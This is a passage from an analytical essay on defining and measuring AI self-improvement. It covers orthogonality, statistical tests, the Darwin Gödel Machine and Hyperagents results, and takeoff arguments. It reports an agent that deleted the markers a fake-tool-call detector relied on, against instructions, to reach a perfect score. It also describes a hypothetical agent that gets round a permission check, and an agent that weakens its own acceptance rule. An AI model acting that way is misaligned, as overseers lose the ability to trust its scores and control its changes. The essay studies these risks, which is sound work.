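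On the evaluative view, only changes that are good by human standards count as "improvement". In ordinary English, the word usually expresses approval. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about enhancing people with drugs or brain stimulation. *Enhancement for well-being is still ethically challenging* quotes John Harris's version of this view: "If it wasn't good for you, it wouldn't be enhancement." Neutral language could also mislead the public. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, quotes the website of a company called Recursive, which describes its work as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". Readers could easily take "self-improving" as a second assurance that the result will be good for them.

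However, Harris's "you" is the person who takes the drug. Under the evaluative view of AI, a change to a machine is judged by whether it is good for somebody else, which can depend on who is using the machine. An agent that gets better at finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Under this view, a tester could measure the gain precisely and still be unable to say whether the agent had improved.

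The general view counts only gains that would serve most goals. The best argument for it is that these gains make self-improvement powerful. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that better reasoning, better technology and more resources would help with a wide range of final goals, so many different agents have reason to seek them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

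"Serving most goals" is harder to define. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, a riskier schedule might give the delivery agent a better chance of a perfect day but lower the average number of punctual parcels. Whether that promotes punctual delivery depends on the account. No change can serve every goal, either. A longer and better route planner would set back an agent whose goal was to keep its code under a thousand lines.

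Counting "most" goals requires some way of weighting them, and equal weights don't work. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains why for search algorithms, which look for the option that scores best on an objective. If an algorithm beats random search on some objectives, it must do worse by the same total amount across the others. Suppose three roads lead out of a depot and each is either clear or jammed, which makes eight possible mornings. An agent that can check two roads will find a clear one on six of those mornings, whichever two it checks. Learning to check a particular road first is a gain only if some mornings are more likely than others.

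One could give simpler objectives more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some algorithms can then beat others, but also that, under weak assumptions, no algorithm a computer could run does much better than random. The damage is limited because the theorems include vast numbers of objectives that no person or machine is likely to have. Better arithmetic probably helps with most goals on any realistic list, but under the general view we can't say whether a gain counts until someone draws up that list.

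### Whether ability and goals are independent

The neutral view matters because systems might not acquire better goals as they become more able. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

The main reason to believe this is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. In the expected-utility formula, the agent's beliefs P and its utility function U are separate terms, so we can replace U without changing anything else. For example, an agent that schedules deliveries well could use the same skill to schedule getaway cars.

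One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could still be true even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system might be excellent at planning but lack whatever else it takes to understand those facts.

The thesis has limits. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are likely or easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the argument for catastrophic risk still depends on the thesis. Training an AI to reason very well about means and ends doesn't guarantee that it will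 care about human welfare or dislike power.

If the thesis is right, a system can become much better at reaching a goal that remains bad. That supports the neutral view by showing that the cases it describes are possible, though it can't prove that "improvement" is the right word for them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is mathematically convenient but highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Turchin raises a similar doubt about machines. His paper-clip AI would neglect abilities that its goal didn't require, so after many rounds of self-improvement, one might be able to guess its goal from what it was good at. He says this could undermine the independence of intelligence and values, but adds that slightly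 relaxing the assumption that they are independent does not make the AI safer.

He seems to be right about safety. In both arguments, goals shape abilities, but only evidence that greater ability leads to better goals would support the evaluative view. A fraud agent with abilities perfectly suited to its goal might be good at imitating bank staff and bad at botany, but its weakness at botany wouldn't protect its victims.

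Turchin's point is a bigger problem for the general view, because a system that chooses its own changes may specialise or even give up abilities. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. His biological example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

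People can also benefit from losing an ability. In *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) define enhancement as any biological or psychological change that increases a person's chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. On this definition, a drug that dulls a soldier's memories of war could be an enhancement. Earp and colleagues contrast this with the more common approach of looking for an increase in some capacity. The general view of AI improvement has the same weakness as that approach, because it counts every loss of a widely useful ability as a step backward.

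### Four cases

The views are easier to compare on particular systems. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Neutral view | Evaluative view | General view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program tunes its own search and wins 60 games in 100 instead of 50 | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count |
| A fraud agent gets money from 50 people in every 1,000 it contacts instead of 20 | Counts | Does not count | Depends on what it learned |
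| A tutoring system keeps pupils online for 35 minutes a day instead of 20, while their average test mark falls from 70 to 62 | Counts if its goal is engagement | Does not count | Depends on what it learned |
| The fraud agent acquires the goal of sorting its owner's mail and stops cheating people | Does not count | Counts | Does not count if its abilities are unchanged |

The chess program is the easiest case, and the neutral view handles it best. Search settings that suit chess are unlikely to help with much else, so the general view implies that a program that wins more chess games hasn't improved. The evaluative view probably gives the right answer, but it oddly requires us to decide first whether stronger chess programs are good for people. They might please hobbyists and also help cheats, but we can tell that the program got better without settling whether it benefits people.

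A bank's security team needs to know that the fraud agent has become two and a half times as effective, and "it has improved" is a normal way to say so, even though many people would find the evaluative view's answer natural. Detectives can say that a burglar has got better without approving of burglary. Like the neutral view, the general view can count the agent's gain as improvement. It wouldn't count memorizing one bank's forms, but it would count learning to write persuasively to anyone, because that skill would also serve a charity appeal or an election campaign.

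For the tutoring system, we first have to identify its goal. The company might say "learning" even though training rewarded minutes online. An observer should check whether, before the change, the tutor usually gave a two-minute explanation when that would have solved a pupil's problem, or stretched out the lesson. If it usually stretched out the lesson, engagement is the better description of its goal, and it has improved at something its makers may not have wanted. If it usually gave the short explanation, its goal was probably learning, and it has got worse even on the neutral view.

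The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a real example of a badly chosen objective in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. He says fairly simple algorithms for maximising clicks on social media have pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people toward extremes. He proposes that machines are *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. This differs from the evaluative view because Russell is defining "beneficial", not "improved". Under his definition, we can say the tutor became better at holding attention but less beneficial to its pupils.

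The fraud agent that starts sorting mail is the hardest case for the neutral view, because everyone except its owner would welcome the change, but the agent has become useless for its previous goal. Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, discusses a similar difficulty with people. If an enhancement is a change that improves a person's well-being, then a treatment that gives someone better motives but makes their own life worse is not an enhancement. Zohny argues that it would count as a disability, but still finds the definition useful for deciding about such treatments.

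A supporter of the neutral view can likewise call the fraud agent's change of goal a correction, and welcome it, without calling it self-improvement.

### Whether every change helps some goal

Under the neutral view, which allows any goal, every change may seem to count as an improvement, because any change makes a system better at something. Suppose the delivery agent deletes its own route planner and its on-time rate falls from 60% to 5%. The agent is now better at leaving parcels in the depot, so even this change would seem to count.

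This objection fails if we specify the goal before judging the change. Under the neutral view, any goal can be the system's goal, but an observer can't choose one after seeing the result. The agent's goal was punctual delivery when it deleted the planner, so the change made it much worse at reaching its goal.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this a general condition. A modification is an improvement only relative to some criterion, and the criterion must remain meaningful as the system changes. They focus mainly on language models that learn from their own output. A new model that learns to reproduce the old one's output exactly is no better, and if it ends up different, the training objective alone doesn't show whether the difference is good. When models from one family propose the changes,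 set the target and judge the results, a rising score may show only that the models agree with each other more.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator. They also describe a much rarer kind of system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human review. The triviality objection is serious for such a system, because it could pass every test by making the tests easier. Someone would have to keep the original criterion and score new versions by it.

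Besides being fixed in advance, the goal has to be specific enough to predict what the system does before the change. If the observer had written down "does something with parcels", almost any change would pass. "Delivers parcels by the promised time" is specific enough, and it rules out many changes.

### Co-improvement as something to aim for

Someone can accept the neutral view without wanting self-improving AI. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that AI that improves itself without people is the wrong goal for the field. They propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI do research together and each improves the other's abilities. Developers would train AI specifically for joint work such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, much as they have trained it to write code.

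Weston and Foerster argue that AI research would be faster and safer if people and AI worked on it together. It would be faster because people and AI currently have different strengths, and because past breakthroughs took a lot of effort and many dead ends, which a good collaborator could reduce. It would be safer because people could see more of the process and steer it, whereas a fully autonomous system might pursue a definition of "solving AI" that ignored human needs.

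This is a proposal about what to build, though it could be mistaken for the evaluative view. Weston and Foerster's table of the meanings of "self-improvement" ranges from ordinary training to a system that designs ever more capable versions of itself, and none of these meanings requires the result to be good for people. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't require this either. Weston and Foerster also warn that self-improvement is dangerous, which would make little sense if the word covered only good changes.

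There is some evidence that human direction still helps. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a follow-up from Weston's group, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to create valid but difficult benchmarks for testing AI research agents, so low scores were good. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own underlying model scored 90 out of 100. When a person told it in one sentence to test whether AI can judge authors' replies to peer reviewers, the score was 84. With a detailed specification and a list of sources chosen by a person, the score fell to 44. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in creating the benchmarks, scored 98, 83 and 66 on the three benchmarks.

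There was only one undirected run, and the agent chose its own topic for it, so the topic may explain some of the difference. On another topic, Claude Opus 5's score fell by only seven points, from 91 with the one-sentence instruction to 84 with the detailed one. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models become more powerful.

Other evidence counts against the claim about speed. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, compares people, AI and combinations of the two. In experiments that also tested AI alone, the combinations did about a third of a standard deviation worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding comparison, because people may not know in advance which will do better, and the experiments cover human–AI work in general rather than AI research. Still, if AI alone becomes the better researcher,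 the case for co-improvement will have to rest on safety.

The safety argument depends on people making real decisions. Conitzer asks whether a judge will ever go against an opaque AI that has labelled a defendant "high-risk". He thinks it would be even harder to resist a superhuman AI vouching for a more capable one. People could then remain part of the process without having much control over it.

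### Saying who the improvement is for

Much of the dispute over the word "improvement" disappears once we say whom or what a change is an improvement *for*. Bostrom observes that mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them. The fraud agent's new skill is an improvement for its goal and a loss for its victims, and supporters of the neutral and evaluative views can both accept that description. The general view can be stated the same way, as the claim that a change is an improvement for most of the goals on a stated list.

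The literature on human enhancement contains a similar solution. In *Well-being and enhancement*, Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane distinguish "functional enhancement", a gain in some power such as vision, from "human enhancement", which makes a person's life go better. The comparison with AI is limited because a person has a life that can go well or badly. Saying that a change is good for the fraud agent's goal means only that the agent will obtain more money, and doesn't imply that it has any well-being.

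People can still disagree about what "improvement" should mean when nobody specifies for whom. The working definition avoids this by referring to the system's own goals. People can also disagree about how often high ability will go with a bad goal in the systems that companies actually train, since the orthogonality thesis is only that the two can go together. Someone who expects capable systems to turn out well will see less danger in self-improvement than someone who doesn't, even if they define it the same way.

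The choice of standard matters when a program decides which changes to keep. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The agent stores the trick as a reusable skill, scores highly on its task and uses the trick again in later work. A model trained on this work may then pick up the trick. If the agent's goal is to complete tasks, the change counts as an improvement under the neutral view, but the firm running the agent should still reject it.

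Gong and colleagues argue for evaluating capability and safety separately, and for including security checks when selecting changes. Combining the two in a single score for how good a change is would be riskier, though someone who holds the evaluative view might prefer it. A large gain in speed could outweigh a small security breach, and the firm's records would show only that the agent had improved.

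## Measuring the gain and deciding what is substantial

Once the system and its goal are settled, determining whether a change counts as deep self-improvement requires measuring how much better the new version reaches the old goal, then deciding whether the difference is substantial. The procedure has five steps.

1. State the goal the system had before the change as a test. For the delivery agent, a parcel passes if it arrives within the promised hour.
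2. Hold outside resources fixed. Both versions get the same vans, the same computing budget and the same number of attempts at each job.
3. Run both versions on fresh tasks, meaning tasks that neither version has trained on and that nobody used to choose between candidates.
4. Estimate the difference in pass rates, with a margin of error.
5. Compare the estimate with a threshold set before anyone saw the results.

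### What it costs to detect a small gain

Suppose the old version delivers a share *p* of its parcels on time and the new version a share *q*. To compare them reliably, each version has to attempt roughly this many parcels:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

The terms in square brackets reflect how much luck affects each version's results. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. One is a significance level of 5%, meaning the test will wrongly detect a difference one time in twenty if the versions are equally good. The other is a power of 80%, meaning the test will detect a real difference four times in five.

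| New on-time rate, if the old rate is 60% | Parcels needed per version |
|---|---|
| 61% | About 37,500 |
| 62% | About 9,300 |
| 65% | About 1,500 |
| 70% | About 350 |
| 85% | About 50 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of parcels needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. At 1,000 deliveries a day, a rise to 85% would be detectable on the first morning, but detecting a rise to 62% takes more than nine days of deliveries for each version.

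Even nine days is optimistic, because the formula treats every parcel as independent evidence, and one snowstorm can delay hundreds of them. If lateness has a correlation of just 0.01 between parcels on the same day, 1,000 parcels carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and each version needs more than three months. A simulator helps because both versions can schedule the same past days, so the snow affects them equally. If 3% of all parcels are late only under the old version and 1% are late only under the new one, about 780 simulated parcels would be enough to detect the two-point gain, though the agent might have improved only in the simulator.

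Chess games are much easier to run than deliveries, but confirming a small gain still takes many of them. According to the chess programmer S. Markov, confirming that a new version of a program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. That is an underestimate if 1% better means an expected result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses. When two equal programs play 10,000 games without draws, the number of wins for each has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A score of 5,050 is one standard deviation above even, so a program that was no better would do at least that well about 16% of the time. Detecting a true win rate of 50.5% with the usual significance and power takes about 78,500 games, or roughly eight days on the same computer.

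Self-modifying systems also try many changes, which raises the chance that a useless one looks like a gain. Suppose the delivery agent tests 20 useless edits at the 5% level. Half the false alarms look like losses, so each edit has a 2.5% chance of looking like a gain. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is to test the best-scoring edit again on fresh tasks.

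### How large a gain is substantial

A gain can be detectable but trivial. With a million parcels per version, a rise from 60% to 60.2% would easily be statistically significant, but it would mean just two more parcels arriving on time each day. What counts as substantial also depends on the scale.

| Change in on-time rate | Gain in percentage points | Late parcels per 1,000 | Reduction in late parcels |
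|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | 2 | 400 to 380 | 5% |
| 60% to 85% | 25 | 400 to 150 | 63% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 90% |

The rise from 99% to 99.9% is the smallest gain in the table in percentage points, but the largest measured by failures, which it cuts tenfold. If each late parcel costs the firm the same refund, percentage points are the better scale, because this gain saves the firm nine refunds a day and another in the table saves it 250. Failure rates matter more when a job has many steps that must all succeed. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of 100-step jobs it completes from 37% to 90%.

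Using the failure rate also helps with agents that are already close to perfect, which could never meet a threshold of ten percentage points. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney's formal definition of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy reports, avoids the problem of a maximum score by allowing only goals on which a program can always score higher if it runs for longer. That rules out an on-time rate, which stops at 100%, but would allow a running count of parcels delivered on time.

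We can also hold the result fixed and compare the resources needed to reach it. If the old agent needs 40 vans to deliver 85% of parcels on time and the new one needs 30, the new agent uses a quarter fewer vans. Yampolskiy distinguishes gains that make a program faster by a constant factor from more fundamental ones that change how its running time grows with the size of the problem. He warns that constant factors can still determine which program is faster in practice. Suppose the old route planner takes *n*² microseconds for *n* parcels and the new one takes 10,000 × *n*. For 1,000 parcels, the new planner is ten times slower, taking 10 seconds instead of 1. For 100,000 parcels, it is ten times faster, taking about 17 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Whether the new planner is a substantial gain, or a gain at all, depends on how many parcels the firm has.

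Optimisation power, a term of Yudkowsky's, is a more abstract scale. As Yampolskiy summarises the idea, a system has a lot of it if it can hit difficult targets in a large space of possibilities. The usual way to put a number on it is:

power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose one possible schedule in 1,000 would deliver at least 60% of parcels on time, and one in a million would deliver at least 85%. The agent's optimisation power then rises from about 10 bits to about 20. In principle, this measure allows comparisons between very different tasks, such as chess and deliveries, but nobody can count the schedules, and the total depends on what one regards as possible. Including a vast number of absurd schedules that deliver no parcels would raise both figures by the same number of bits, so the gain would still be about 10 bits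 but would no longer be a doubling.

No scale has a natural threshold for a substantial gain, just as there is no natural height at which people become tall. An arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the observer chooses it in advance and states it. For the delivery agent, a gain could count as substantial if it cuts late parcels by at least a quarter, raising the on-time rate from 60% to at least 70%. The margin of error also matters. If each version attempts 1,000 parcels and the new one delivers 72% on time, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 8 to 16 points. The agent has clearly improved, but perhaps not by the required 10 points. If each version attempted 10,000 parcels with the same result, the interval would run from 10.7 to 13.3 points, and the gain would qualify because the whole interval is above 10.

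### Gains that come with losses

A single pass rate can hide a loss somewhere else. All twelve RSI-Env runs, for example, got worse on at least one benchmark. Such trade-offs are common enough that a test should check for them, but not every change involves one. An edit that produces identical schedules in half the time leaves the firm no worse off, so Yampolskiy's claim that "no change is strictly an improvement" is too strong if taken literally.

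The observer should therefore list the other results that matter, such as damaged parcels and fuel, and set the largest acceptable loss on each. Detecting these losses can require a far bigger test than detecting the gain. Suppose a change raises the on-time rate from 60% to 85% but also raises the share of damaged parcels from 1% to 2%. Fifty parcels per version will reveal the gain, but detecting the extra damage takes about 2,300 per version. A small test that finds no loss is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

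### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Self-modifying coding agents are a good test case for the procedure because their makers publish scores from before and after. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple agent made of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model reads the records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The system then tests the resulting child, which joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

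Zhang and colleagues kept the weaker agents because a feature that doesn't help at once may make later improvements possible. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *c*)

Here *a* is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and *c* is how many working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that scores 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so it still has some chance.

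In one run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. If the system had required every step to pass the five-step test, it would have cut off that line. The test is therefore better suited to comparing the start and end of a series than to choosing each step. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described by Ren and colleagues, guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

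After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of issues from real software projects. In a separate run, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Some changes improved the agent's tools, for example by letting it replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Others changed how it worked, so that it made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

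Luck can't explain gains of this size. Even if each version had attempted only 60 SWE-bench tasks, a gap of 30 points would be more than three times its standard error. But the Polyglot run shows why the tasks should be new to the system. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 exercises that the system used to compare agents. It rose 16.5 points on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. The gain on unused exercises was probably even smaller, because the full benchmark includes those 50.

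The SWE-bench run had a different weakness. The model proposing improvements could see the hidden tests for tasks an agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes by hand and found no sign that any had stored answers. Testing the finished agent under new conditions gives better evidence. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, while the original agent scored 14.2%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the finished agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%.

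The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% on Polyglot, while the original agent scored 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the difference is about three exercises out of 225 and could easily be chance.

They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
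|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent writes every change tests whether better coding agents also make better changes to themselves. The full system scored 10 or 11 points higher, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that the agents improved at all. On Polyglot the difference is five exercises out of 50, or about one standard error. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems stable, but a fair comparison needs repeated runs of the other version too. Both versions had 80 rounds, but the full system used more resources, with its SWE-bench run costing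 about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for the other version.

The same problem affects the comparison between the first and last agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run, as one would expect if they make several attempts per task. The original agent might score well above 20% if it had the same budget as the better agents. Discovering that extra attempts help is a real improvement, but under the procedure it would count fully only if the new agent still did better than the original on the same budget per task.

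### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* tests whether a system can also improve the way it improves itself. Its agents are programs with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

The experiments covered programming, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A reward function is the formula that scores the robot's behaviour during training. The figures below are medians over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

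| Task | Starting agent | Best agents | Human-designed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | None given |
| Paper review | 0.000 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

Most of the 71-point gain in paper review came from fixing the output format. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. There are only two possible answers, and one later version that accepted 99% of papers still scored 0.49, so the gain in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 71. All 71 points count under the test as stated, but an engineer could have gained about 50 of them by fixing the format.

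The robot task used a more demanding fresh test. During the run, the agents wrote rewards that taught the robot to walk forward, but for the final test they had to write a reward for raising its body as high as possible. Nearly all the best agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which raises its body higher than standing tall does.

Letting the meta agent change seems to matter. When the original meta agent stayed fixed, the median score was 0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safest to conclude that they did about as well without the customisation.

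A system could score better because it has improved at the task or at making improvements. To separate these, *Hyperagents* defines imp@*k* as the gain in test score from a starting task agent to the best of up to *k* new ones made by a fixed meta agent. On mathematics grading, the original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0 in 50 attempts. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, and had never graded mathematics, achieved 0.630. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had built tools for tracking scores and storing notes on which changes had worked.

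This is good evidence of what Turchin calls meta-improvement, though the original task agent again started at zero because of its output format. The advantage shrank with time. When both parts could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system reached 0.640 starting from the evolved agents and 0.610 starting from the original one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved improver helped the system early on, but it isn't clear that it led to a better final result.

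One of the mathematics graders shows the kind of trade-off Yampolskiy had in mind. The system started from a grader that people had designed and raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The share of solutions the grader recognised correctly rose by 18.5 percentage points for almost-correct solutions and by 10.5 points for partly correct ones, but fell by 6 points for fully correct ones. Competition organisers who cared most about never marking down a perfect solution might prefer the old grader.

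### Whose goal the benchmark stands for

These scores approximately measure progress toward the researchers' goals. The paper-review score, for instance, measures agreement with past committees, which is not the same as judging papers well. The agents' behaviour suggests that their own goal is roughly to complete whatever task they are given in the prompt. On ordinary programming tasks the two goals usually coincide, so the benchmark is a reasonable test of both.

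They diverged in another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. Their software recorded a special marker whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 by avoiding such imitations and using real tools throughout.

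One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that recorded the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer identify them.

Judged by what the researchers intended, that agent had not solved the problem. It is harder to tell whether it was pursuing a high score. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier record of tool use, which a programmer might do innocently. Selection by score would favour the change whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that such behaviour was more common when the code was visible.

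Both projects kept the language model's weights, the tasks and the scoring fixed. The main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing parents. When *Hyperagents* let the agents rewrite that rule, they scored 0.491 on average across paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. These differences could be due to chance.

Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were deep depends on the threshold. On SWE-bench, its failure rate fell from 80% to 50%, a cut of 37.5%, which would meet the one-quarter standard used for the delivery agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the rate fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, a cut of about 19%, which would fall short of that standard. Both gains would meet a threshold of ten percentage points. The SWE-bench result is a strong candidate for deep self-improvement at programming if the gain holds up in a comparison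 at equal cost. It is fairly shallow in the engineers' sense of "deep" because the weights never changed.

### Keeping the range of models bounded

Fresh tasks can show that a gain was an illusion, but only after the agent has made the change. The theorem on curve-fitting agents in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* offers protection in advance, provided that the range of patterns the agent could come to fit stays bounded. To see how to measure that range, suppose the delivery agent predicts whether a parcel will be late from the time its van leaves. It fits a curve to past deliveries and predicts "late" wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it allows only one cut-off, such as "late after 8 a.m.". A polynomial of degree *d* can cross zero up to *d* times, so it can match any pattern of late and punctual parcels at *d* + 1 different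 departure times.

The VC dimension of a set of models is the largest number of cases that the set can match in this way, whatever the outcomes. For polynomials of degree *d* it is *d* + 1, so it grows without limit if the agent keeps raising the degree.

The theorem applies to the whole set of models that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. A fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best of these models, for every possible source of data, if and only if the set has finite VC dimension. Limiting the complexity of each version separately isn't enough. An agent that used one fixed prediction rule at a time would look very simple at every step, but if it could switch among endlessly many rules, it could still end up with one that fitted whatever chance patterns its records contained.

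This separates two kinds of self-modification. A new training schedule changes how the agent searches for a model but not which models it could find. Adding features, layers or memory can let it find models it couldn't before.

The VC dimension also makes it possible to state the approval rule in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* exactly. The agent may keep a change that stays under the cap only if, on separate test data:

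new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one, for any model under the cap. The rule subtracts it twice because the old version may have been unlucky in the test and the new one lucky. The margin τ is the real improvement that remains. Leaving out constant factors, ε is about:

√((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

*K* is the cap on the VC dimension, *n* is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With *K* = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 test deliveries, ε is about 3.6 percentage points, so a change has to cut the measured late rate by more than 7 points. Raising *K* gives the agent more room to change, but each change then needs more evidence to justify it. With *K* = 100, a change has to cut the rate by more than 20 points, or the firm needs about 79,000 test deliveries to keep the 7-point threshold.

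The margin also limits how many changes the agent can accept. Suppose 40% of parcels are late and the best model under the cap would leave 10% late. If τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most 15 changes. Unlike the ordinary significance test, this rule lets the agent reuse the same test data for any number of proposed changes, because ε covers every model under the cap at once. The firm has to fix the cap and margins before looking at the data.

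The guarantee doesn't cover data from a changing source, such as a city's roads. It is also a worst-case result, and very flexible models often predict well in practice, so an agent that exceeds every bound may still be accurate even though the guarantee no longer applies. No one has yet found a usable measure of the range for an agent that edits its own tools and code, so a firm can't set a meaningful *K* for something like the Darwin Gödel Machine. For now, it would have to rely on fresh tasks and repeated runs.

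Any such rule fails if the agent can edit it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* notes that an agent that gains from accepting more changes may have reason to weaken the rule that limits them. The deleted markers show how easily a self-modifying system can disable a check, even without a clear motive. The courier firm should keep the delivery records, the test cases and the threshold where the agent can't change them.

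## Using the definition in an argument about takeoff

The standard argument for a fast takeoff has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with almost any goal has reason to improve itself.
2. At some level of ability, it can.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier or larger.
4. Therefore the system's ability will rise fast and far.

Every line is about improvement, but the thing that has to improve changes along the way.

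| Line of the argument | What has to get better |
|---|---|
| 1. Reason to improve | How well the system reaches its own goal |
| 2. Ability to improve | The same, which takes some skill at changing AI systems |
| 3. Improvements that build on each other | The skill at changing AI systems |
| 4. A fast, large rise | Capability across many tasks |

The delivery agent that started checking live traffic fits lines 1 and 2 but not line 3, because it became more punctual without getting better at rewriting software. The argument works only if improvement of one kind also produces improvement of the other kinds.

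### Why a system would want to improve itself

If improving means getting better at reaching one's own goal, premise 1 is nearly true by definition. An agent that always takes the action that best serves its goal will change itself whenever that is the best action. Anyone making the argument must still show that changing itself will often be the best action. Omohundro argues that it will be, because changes to oneself last. A better route planner helps the delivery agent every day from then on, while a single good route helps it for only a morning.

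Whether the planner is worth building depends on how many deliveries the agent loses while building it and how long the agent will use it. Suppose the rewrite would halt deliveries for ten days and then raise the on-time rate from 60% to 65%. The agent loses 6,000 on-time deliveries and then gains 50 a day, so it breaks even after 120 days of use. If the firm plans to replace the agent in three months, the rewrite is a mistake. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* makes the general objection that if greater intelligence takes a lot of time and computing to find, even a perfectly rational system might do better to use the intelligence it already has or acquire better sensors. The delivery agent might gain more from a tracker in each van. It might also decide against the rewrite to avoid losing its goal, as Salib argues.

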